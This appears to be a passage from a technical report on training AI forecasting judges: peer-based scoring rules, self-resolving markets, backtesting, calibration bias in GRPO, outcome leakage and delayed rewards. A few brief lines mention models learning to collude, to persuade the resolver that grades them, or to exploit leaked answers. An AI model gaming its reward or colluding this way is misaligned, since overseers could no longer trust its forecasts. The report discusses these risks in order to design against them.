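*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version of the second approach. Organizers divide forecasters into groups and pay each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to give.

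The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to different incentives and gave them ten forecasting tasks. People under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. However, Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the participants were predicting a separate team of superforecasters, who were scored against outcomes. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when two ordinary groups predict each other.

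Proxy scoring rules compare each forecast with a combination of other people's forecasts, such as their average. If *p* is the forecast and *m* is that average, the Brier version is:

Proxy score = (p − m)²

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the value they expect *m* to have. Suppose a forecaster has seen unpublished results and believes the chance is 80%, but expects the others to average 65%. Reporting 80% would make their expected score worse by 0.15², or about 0.02, than reporting 65%, so the rule rewards forecasters for withholding private information, even though it is the most useful information they have.

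This may not matter much in practice if people assume that the crowd knows better than they do. Lehmann describes an experiment on low-probability events in which proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the ordinary Brier score. But after reviewing more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding unverifiable answers, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. One reason is that people do not understand how their answers affect their pay. This matters less for an AI judge, because training adjusts the model to the reward without requiring it to understand the rule. But training can also lead models to collude in ways that people would miss.

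### Correcting a label with known error rates

Surrogate scoring rules start from a noisy label and correct for its errors. For example, a panel might judge in 2027 whether a 20-year project is on course to succeed. Its verdict is a surrogate for the real outcome and will sometimes be wrong.

Let *e*₁ be the chance that the panel says "no" when the true outcome is "yes", and *e*₀ the chance that it says "yes" when the true outcome is "no". Let S₁ and S₀ be the Brier scores the judge would receive if the true outcome were "yes" or "no". The trainers want replacement scores, R₁ for a "yes" verdict and R₀ for a "no" verdict, that average out to the right score in either case:

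(1 − e₁)R₁ + e₁R₀ = S₁

e₀R₁ + (1 − e₀)R₀ = S₀

Solving these two equations gives:

R₁ = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

R₀ = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose the panel misses 20% of successes and wrongly declares success in 10% of failures, and the judge says 80%. Then S₁ is 0.04 and S₀ is 0.64, which gives:

R₁ = (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.7 ≈ −0.131

R₀ = (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.7 ≈ 0.726

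If the project will succeed, the judge's expected score is 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726, or 0.04, the same score it would have received from the true outcome. If the project will fail, the expected score is 0.64, which also matches the score from the true outcome. Without the correction, a judge trained on projects with a true success rate of 80% would learn to predict 66%, because that is how often the panel answers "yes".

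The correction removes the bias but adds noise. In this example, comparing two judges takes about 2.9 times as many questions as it would with true outcomes. As the sum of the two error rates approaches 100%, the denominator approaches zero and the label becomes useless.

Trainers also need to know the forecasters' error rates. They can measure them on questions that have already resolved, but a panel that does well on two-year projects may do worse on 20-year ones. Trainers can also infer the rates from how often forecasters agree, provided their errors are independent. Two forecasters who each err independently on 10% of questions will agree on 82% of them. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree every time, and the calculation will put their error rate at zero.

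Despite this weakness, comparing forecasters with one another can help identify good ones before any question resolves. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested five such methods, including proxy and surrogate scoring, on 14 sets of human forecasts. The researchers ranked people by agreement-based scores and combined the predictions of roughly the top tenth. This consistently did better than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) adopted surrogate scoring for a project on about 3,000 published papers because other teams planned only about 250 replications.

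### Markets that settle without an outcome

A self-resolving prediction market uses its own last forecast in place of the outcome. In the design that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) present in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed chance, say 5%, which makes it last 20 forecasts on average. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment based on how much they improved the forecast, with the final forecast *r* standing in for the truth. A trader who moves the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives:

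Payment = r · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − r) · ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

For example, if Ana moves the market from 50% to 70% and the final forecast is 80%, she gains about 0.17. If the final forecast is 40%, she loses about 0.17.

This design deals with the private-information problem in proxy scoring. A trader who believes the probability is 80% because of unpublished results can expect the final trader to take that forecast into account and add further information. The trader therefore expects the final forecast to be 80% on average, and has no reason to say 65%. Traders may still be tempted to mislead the final trader, but paying the last few traders a flat fee removes most of that temptation, because later information dilutes the influence of everyone before them.

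Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each trader does best by being honest if the others are honest. The proof assumes that:

- traders are perfectly rational and care only about their expected payment;
- they start from the same prior beliefs, and all know this;
- different private information always leads to different probabilities;
- their pieces of information are independent once the true outcome is given;
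- enough informed traders take part.

The result does not rule out other equilibria. Traders earn nothing if nobody moves the forecast, which discourages them from simply agreeing to leave it unchanged, but they might still coordinate in other ways.

Honesty also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If all the traders rely on the same flawed study, they can honestly agree on 85% when the true chance is 30%, and the market will pay them for it. The independence assumption rules out this case, but AI judges are especially likely to violate it because they often share training data or are copies of one model.

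When most traders share an error, a trader who is right can also be penalized. Suppose a market in early 2025 put the chance of some AI milestone by the end of 2026 at 5%, and one trader moved it to 60%. If later traders move it back to 5% and payouts are based on that price, the trader loses about 0.70. If payouts were instead based on the outcome and the milestone was reached, the same trade would earn about 2.48. A judge trained on the first payout would learn to repeat the other traders' error.

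### Short-run questions as early labels

Trainers can also deal with the delay by finding short-run questions that bear on the long-run one. A judge that estimates the risk from AI by 2100 can also predict developments by 2030, and trainers can score those predictions then.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their views the most.

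By Bayes' rule, moving a sceptic from 0.12% (odds of about 1 to 832) to 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would take a result about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Few events before 2030 could be that informative, so a gap this large is hard to close.

There is also a gap in what the early label tests. Suppose a judge gives a 50% chance that AI systems will acquire some dangerous ability by 2030. It says that the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 30% if they do and 10% if they do not. The outcome in 2030 scores the 50% but provides no direct test of the 30% or the 10%. (Surrogate indices, which estimate a decision's long-run effects from early measurements, depend on a similar link.)

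There is limited evidence that early labels work. In the 25-year study, nuclear experts were ahead at both five and 25 years, while border experts had no lead at either. This suggests that a short-run lead can last when the short and long questions concern the same topic. But there were only two topics, and some of the same events counted at both horizons.

The choice of short-run questions also affects who looks credible. In the persuasion tournament, experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. A trainer who used only those questions would favour the experts, who were also more worried about AI in the long run, while one who used the climate technology questions would favour the superforecasters. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests using reciprocal scoring to assess how informative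 a question is. This would give a quick answer, but the forecasters could all be wrong about which questions are informative.

Trainers can also check whether a judge's short-run and long-run forecasts are consistent. If the risk of an event is constant and the judge gives it a 20% chance of happening within five years, the judge should give it 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that their forecasters differed from such calculations by an average of eight percentage points, and that nuclear experts came closest. Trainers can run this check before the outcome is known, but a judge can pass it even if all its forecasts are wrong.

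A better test of early labels will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute plans to use the 2030 outcomes to find out whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight.

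## Training on past questions with the outcome hidden

Trainers can often avoid waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened but are not covered in the model's training data. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Trainers can pick an event that resolved after the cutoff, show the model only information from before the outcome was known, ask for a probability, and immediately reward the model based on the actual outcome. Researchers call this backtesting when they use it to test a model, and the same setup works for training.

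The wait for the outcome must be over before training begins, which limits the method to fairly short delays. A model whose cutoff was 18 months ago can learn this way only from questions that took less than 18 months to resolve, so backtesting cannot supply labels for forecasts about 2050.

### The predictor and the resolver

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues keep two models strictly apart. The predictor is the model they train. The resolver is a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which finds out what happened and which they never train. Each example goes through these steps:

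1. The researchers freeze a collection of news articles at a prediction date.
2. Software uses only those articles to write a yes-or-no question about a later event.
3. The resolver reads later articles and declares whether the event happened. The researchers discard questions it cannot settle with high confidence.
4. During training, the predictor reads the question and articles from before the prediction date, reasons about them, and gives a probability.
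5. The log score turns the probability and the outcome into a reward.

The predictor never sees the later articles, and the resolver never sees the predictor's probability or reasoning. If the resolver could see them, the predictor might learn to persuade it, as Alice learned to impersonate the judge in the mathematics game.

Turtel and colleagues treat the resolver's errors as noise, but some may be systematic. If the resolver tends to answer "no" whenever an event got little news coverage, the predictor will learn to give obscure events low probabilities.

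### One step of training

Most of these studies use some form of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model answers the same question several times, and each response ends in a probability. The trainers give each response a reward, then subtract the group's average reward to get the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

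Suppose a model gives four forecasts of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the same event. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of −0.2475. If it does not, they are −0.04, −0.25, −0.49 and −0.81, with an average of −0.3975. The table shows the advantages and their averages if the true chance of the event is 0.7.

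| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3925 | +0.3575 | −0.1675 |
| 0.5 | −0.0025 | +0.1475 | +0.0425 |
| 0.7 | +0.1575 | −0.0925 | +0.0825 |
| 0.9 | +0.2375 | −0.4125 | +0.0425 |

The advantages all change sign with the outcome, so a single question can easily push the model the wrong way. But over many similar questions, the honest forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage.

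Training moves the model towards the correct probability unevenly. If an event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.08 better than a forecast of 0.7 when the event happens, and 0.32 worse when it doesn't. The model therefore usually gets a small push towards overconfidence, and an occasional large push back corrects it.

GRPO handles credit assignment crudely, because every word of a response gets the same advantage. If a bad argument happens to end in a good forecast, training reinforces the bad argument as well. Sampling several responses to the same question helps a little, since they all face the same outcome and differ only in what the model wrote. (Some researchers also reward the reasoning itself.)

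### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

After subtracting the average, the original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that every question has a similar influence on training. This is fairly harmless in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, but in forecasting it shrinks the large corrections that keep the model calibrated.

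Suppose the four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the true chance is still 0.7. If the event happens, all four forecasts are fairly good, and the standard deviation of their rewards is 0.057. If it doesn't happen, the standard deviation is 0.168. Dividing by these standard deviations roughly triples the strength of training updates from events that happen, relative to updates from events that don't.

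| Forecast | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

With division, the honest forecast has a negative average advantage and 0.9 has the best one. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the general form of this bias for yes-or-no events. If *q* is the true chance and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations when the event does and does not happen, then with large groups training aims for:

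Distorted target = (q/σ₁) / [q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀]

For the group above, this is about 0.87. The error also compounds. If the forecasts cluster tightly around the correct 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once they cluster around 0.84, the target is about 0.93, and it keeps moving towards certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true chance. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% for every category with a true chance below one half and to 99% for every category above it. They then trained a small language model to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was about the same (67% and 68%), so trainers who only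 tracked accuracy would have missed the problem.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. For these questions, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one answer to another, although in the paper's experiments it again produced overconfidence. The newer forecasting studies leave out the division.

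### What four training studies found

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. For each question, they picked a random date when the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each because on a second pass it could remember the outcomes. A second experiment added 100,000 questions that software had written from sources such as news articles.

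With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Leaving out the division reduced this to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. ReMax is a related method that compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of the group's average.

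| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model at least as accurate as o1, a much larger model, but still far less accurate than the market. Even so, its forecasts contained some information that market prices did not. In a simulation that bought one share per question at the market price plus a cent, the ReMax model made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, almost all of it from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%.

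*Future-as-Label* used fewer questions and got a larger improvement. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions. On 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and reduced its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A version of Qwen3 with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211 without this training. On 500 questions written by software, training improved the smaller model's score from 0.243 to 0.198.

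The untrained model's score was poor, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning simple patterns, such as the fact that most events people ask about do not happen. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely improved its score, which suggests that its errors were mostly systematic.

Yes-or-no questions have another weakness as training data: a model with bad reasoning will often still favor the correct answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster mostly on questions with short written answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. One language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and about 52,000 remained after a second model checked them.

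OpenForecaster gives an answer and its estimated probability *c* that the answer is right. Its Brier-style reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the model reports *c* honestly, the expected reward is c². A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected reward of only 0.0025, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with *c* = 0. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525. The extra point does not depend on *c*, so the model still has no reason to misreport its confidence. With this change, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

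OpenForecaster, which has 8 billion parameters, got a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b on 302 questions from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning unrelated to forecasting. This suggests that a model can learn to recognize its own uncertainty from outcomes in one field and use that skill in others, which is encouraging for AI judges.

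The forecasting company Mantic published the fourth study, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, in March 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service it used. Mantic first had research agents collect background information on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" It then trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast when each event would happen, as a mixture of scenarios, and used that forecast to get the probability that the event would happen before the deadline.

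Mantic tested the model on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, using a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models tested. Without the research and the scenario tools, training added only three points, and the trained model's score stayed below that of an untrained model that had them.

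The trained model's forecasts also differed from those of other models, which made them useful to combine with the others. The best mix of five forecasts had two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The seven-point gain in Mantic's test may come partly from memory. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test quarter in spring 2025. Background articles supplied with a question from late 2025 may mention what happened that spring, and the model could have learned some of those facts in training.

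### Which scoring rule to use as the reward

Strictly proper scoring rules all reward honest forecasts, but they weigh mistakes differently, so they may lead to different models. Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compared five strictly proper scoring rules by training gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions and changing only the reward. One rule, the spherical score, divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Two others come from the beta family, which lets trainers choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%.

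The table shows results on 965 other questions. The last column measures discrimination as the chance that an event that happened got a higher probability than one that did not.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
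| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score. Of the 965 events, 28.5% happened, so always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Even the untrained model did better than that. Beta(8,8) had the smallest effect and left calibration almost as poor as before, probably because it puts most of its weight on errors near 50% and so rewards the model little for distinguishing 85% from 95%.

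The differences between the other four are small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a better average Brier score (0.1651 compared with 0.1662). Individual Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. Average discrimination was identical, but the log-trained models were still better calibrated.

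A statistical breakdown also suggests that the Brier-trained models use more of the relevant information, while the log-trained ones give less erratic forecasts. A trainer who plans to average several forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier score, since averaging removes much of the erratic variation. These results come from one model and one set of questions, so the choice between the two scoring rules matters less than leaving out the division.

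### Training the model to find its own evidence

In the four studies, software collected the headlines, articles or research notes for the model being trained, so the model could not learn from the reward how to search. By contrast, Ye and colleagues let a model search an archive of dated news articles, read what it found and then forecast. They also asked about each event on several dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training examples.

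Training on one date per event improved the Brier score (on the original 0-to-2 scale) from 0.731 to 0.668, and training on several dates improved it to 0.626. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. However, the extra examples are not independent, because all forecasts of one event share a single outcome.

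To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave several other models the articles that the trained model and its untrained version had found. Each forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging evidence better, and a small part came from finding better evidence.

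A version of the model that kept notes from one date to the next did no better than the version without notes. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause is credit assignment. Their method rewards each forecast separately, so the model gets no reward for writing a note that improves a later forecast.

Training on ready-made evidence can teach a model to search less. When Ye and colleagues applied Chandak and colleagues' method to the same starting model, the model's use of search and other tools fell from 12.4 to 8.3 times per forecast. Its Brier score got worse on one of their two tests and better on the other.

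Other researchers have trained small models to look things up. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web and financial data for more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That gap is too small to rank the two models, but the smaller model cost about 5% as much. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models news summaries or old versions of Wikipedia pages. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This is weaker evidence of skill than predicting outcomes would be, because matching the market is easier.

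### How the outcome leaks in

A backtest is useful only if the outcome stays hidden, because leakage can ruin both the training and the test. Web search is the most obvious source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A language model rated the pages and agreed with human ratings about three quarters of the time.

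The leaks came from several sources:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Sidebars.** An article from 2016 had a link to news of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which was the answer to the question.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, so there had been no war by 2024.

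Search rankings can also leak information about later events, even if every page is old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose someone tests a model in January 2024 on resolved questions, and one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not be known until 2036. This is the censored-label problem from forecasting tournaments, but here the model can exploit it. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another.

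A related problem is that questions software writes from news articles can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. On the dataset's yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

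A model's training data may also include later information than its developers think, because knowledge cutoffs are approximate and later stages of training can add newer material. Alibaba reports no cutoff for Qwen3, and when Chandak and colleagues asked the models, they got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Alibaba released the models in April 2025. *Future-as-Label* used predictions dated from July 2024 for training and from February 2025 for testing, so Qwen3's original training data may have included some of the outcomes. Its score of 0.247 before the paper's training suggests that it had memorized few of them, though that training might have improved its use of the ones it had memorized.

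One training question can leak the answer to another. A model that learns who won an election can easily predict who won the earlier primary. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then only practises predicting the near future, since it has just learned about everything up to that point. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so leakage may be a minor problem when the questions cover many unrelated events.

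### What leakage does to scores

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaked answers on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most (lower is better). A developer who tested search only with the leaking pages would think it had turned a useless forecaster into an excellent one. The effect would be smaller over all questions, because many have no page that reveals the answer.

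Even partial leakage has a large effect on a forecast's score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leaked forecast as a weighted average of the leak-free forecast and the outcome. If the outcome has weight *w*, the leak multiplies the forecast's distance from the outcome by 1 − *w* and its Brier score by (1 − *w*)². Suppose the leak-free forecast is 60% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome raises it to 80% and lowers the score to 0.04, giving three quarters of the improvement that a full leak would.

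Leakage during training also rewards a model for finding the answer in its reading material, which does not help with questions whose answers nobody has published yet. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, some of which contained their own answers, it became worse at forecasting. After they removed these leaks, training on the same number of questions improved it. Training on 10,000 questions that passed all their quality checks improved it more.

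### Which defences work

Filtering search results by date is not enough by itself. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three more safeguards: a language model that checks the results for leaks, date limits on every other tool, and a block on websites that would reveal how the question resolved.

Filters like these miss some leaks. Paleka and colleagues note that the filters can also make forecasting too easy. If someone updated an article after the event, the filter removes the whole page, including the original version, which may have pointed towards the wrong answer.

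A frozen archive is safer because nobody can update the pages in it. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and allowed only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. They left the extra month because late reporting can make the recorded date later than the event. Even with this restriction, the articles raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models they tested. But an archive contains much less than the web. A simple keyword search or an older search model would also prevent leaks through ranking, but it would probably find worse evidence.

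Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answer would be known by now, whatever it turned out to be. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues followed a similar rule in their Polymarket test, including only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. The safest cutoff to assume for a model's knowledge is its release date, since fixed weights cannot contain information about later events. Using the release date leaves fewer usable questions, especially for new models.

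Developers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061, because they knew more about the world shortly after their cutoff than long after it.

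One proposed way to correct for leakage is to compare the model with a second one whose earlier cutoff rules it out. Suppose the first model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, where lower is better, while the second scores 0.19 and 0.21 on the same questions. The first model's score is 0.05 worse on the later questions, and the second's is 0.02 worse. The 0.03 difference is the estimated effect of leakage, so the first model's corrected score on the early questions is 0.18. This assumes both models' knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate.

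Another option is to look for a sudden jump in the scores at the cutoff, since real skill should change gradually while memory of outcomes stops abruptly. In tests on models with planted leaks, both methods found the leaks and gave no false alarm for a clean model. But they only correct test scores and cannot repair a judge that learned from leaked answers. The surest protection is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, which again requires waiting for outcomes.

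## Training on live questions and filling in the reward later

Trainers can't reward a model's forecast until the outcome is known. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store each forecast with the work that led to it and add the reward a day later, a step they call backfilling.

### One day in FutureWorld

The system repeats the same cycle every day:

1. Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F.
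2. A language model removes questions that nobody could check, that do not matter or that are unsafe, which leaves about 2,000. Software then picks 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects and are not too similar.
3. At 20:00, the model in training receives these questions, whose outcomes should be known the next day. It answers each one four times, and each time it must search the web at least once before giving a probability.
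4. The system stores every run, including the reasoning, the searches, the search results and the final probability.
5. At 20:30 the next evening, programs written for each source look up the outcomes. Where they find one, the system attaches a reward to the stored runs. The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 (the worst possible) if the run did not end in a valid probability.
6. GRPO updates the model by comparing the four runs on each question.

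The model writes the searches, but websites supply the results, so training updates the model only on the text it wrote. This lets it learn what to search for. Credit assignment is still crude, because a useful search gets a low reward if the model then misreads the results.

### What eight days of training achieved

Han and colleagues trained three open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days, which comes to 4,000 questions and 16,000 runs for each model before any were lost. They saved a version of each model every day, then tested the eight saved versions and the untrained one on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training went on, with gains in most subjects.

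This is good evidence that backfilled rewards can train a model, but weaker evidence about what the models learned. The 500 test questions share a date, so a single heatwave or fall in share prices could affect many of them. As in *Future-as-Label*, some of the improvement may come from simple patterns, such as how rarely the temperature falls within a given two-degree range.

The trained models also improved on a harder daily test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, and sometimes beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. However, this test has at most 50 questions a day, and scores vary a lot from day to day. GPT-5.4 scored 47.4 on May 3 and 21.7 on May 5, so beating it on one day is weak evidence that a model is better.

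Another limitation is that the models could read prediction markets and betting odds while searching. Han and colleagues note that other forecasting systems also allow this, and that nobody has systematically studied its effects. As on ForecastBench, a model may learn to copy the market's price, which would not help it judge claims that have no market. Trainers could prevent this by blocking prediction market and betting websites.

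### What discarding late outcomes costs

Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable outcome at 20:30 the next day. Some sources published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions permanently, even if the outcome appears an hour later.

At that rate, a batch of 500 questions provides about 322 outcomes, and about 713 of the 2,000 stored runs go unused. The system would need about 777 questions to get 500 outcomes.

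Asking more questions makes up for the lost data but does not remove bias. Suppose 30% of events happen, and sources report 80% of the "yes" outcomes on time but only 60% of the "no" outcomes. The system then discards 34% of its questions, about the same share as FutureWorld did, and 36% of the remaining answers are "yes". A model trained on them will learn to predict 36% instead of 30%, however many questions it gets. Postponements can cause this bias. If a company delays a product launch, the right answer to "Will it launch on Tuesday?" is "no", and a model trained without such questions will overestimate how often launches happen on time.

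The easiest way to handle questions that haven't resolved is to check them again later. In their daily test, Han and colleagues wait two days instead of one so that more questions resolve. They leave training with longer delays to future work.

### Why a pending question is not a "no"

When questions take months to resolve, trainers may want to start training before they know all the outcomes, which brings back the problem of censored labels. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether a certain event will happen within a year, and 300 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. The table shows what trainers would see at different times.

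| Months elapsed | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | "Yes" share of resolved questions | "Yes" share if pending counts as "no" | Pending questions that will become "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 0 | 100% | 7.5% | 24.3% |
| 6 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 15% | 17.6% |
| 9 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 22.5% | 9.7% |
| 12 | 300 | 700 | 30% | 30% | none left |

Neither way of counting gives the correct 30% before the year is over, and collecting a million questions instead of 1,000 would not change these percentages.

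Even a few questions that resolve early can distort a large dataset. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions collected in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which was in the dataset only because they had already done so. Including those 35 questions raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, enough to make well-calibrated forecasters look too cautious.

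Lehmann's remedy, like Paleka and colleagues', is to use only questions whose deadlines have passed, but trainers then have to set aside outcomes they already know and wait for the rest. For example, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and nobody can score them fairly this way until 2038.

Where possible, it is better to ask when the event will happen. A judge could give one probability for each quarter of the year. After three months, all 1,000 questions would have a final answer for the first quarter, 75 "yes" and 925 "no", so the correct forecast for that quarter would be 7.5%. Trainers could score that part of the forecast immediately, but they could not yet score the probabilities for later quarters.

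If only a one-year forecast is available, assuming that the risk is constant gives an estimate for a shorter period. A forecast of 30% for the year then implies 8.5% for the first quarter, close to the actual 7.5%. The assumption would work badly for events that cluster just before a deadline, such as budget agreements.

### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

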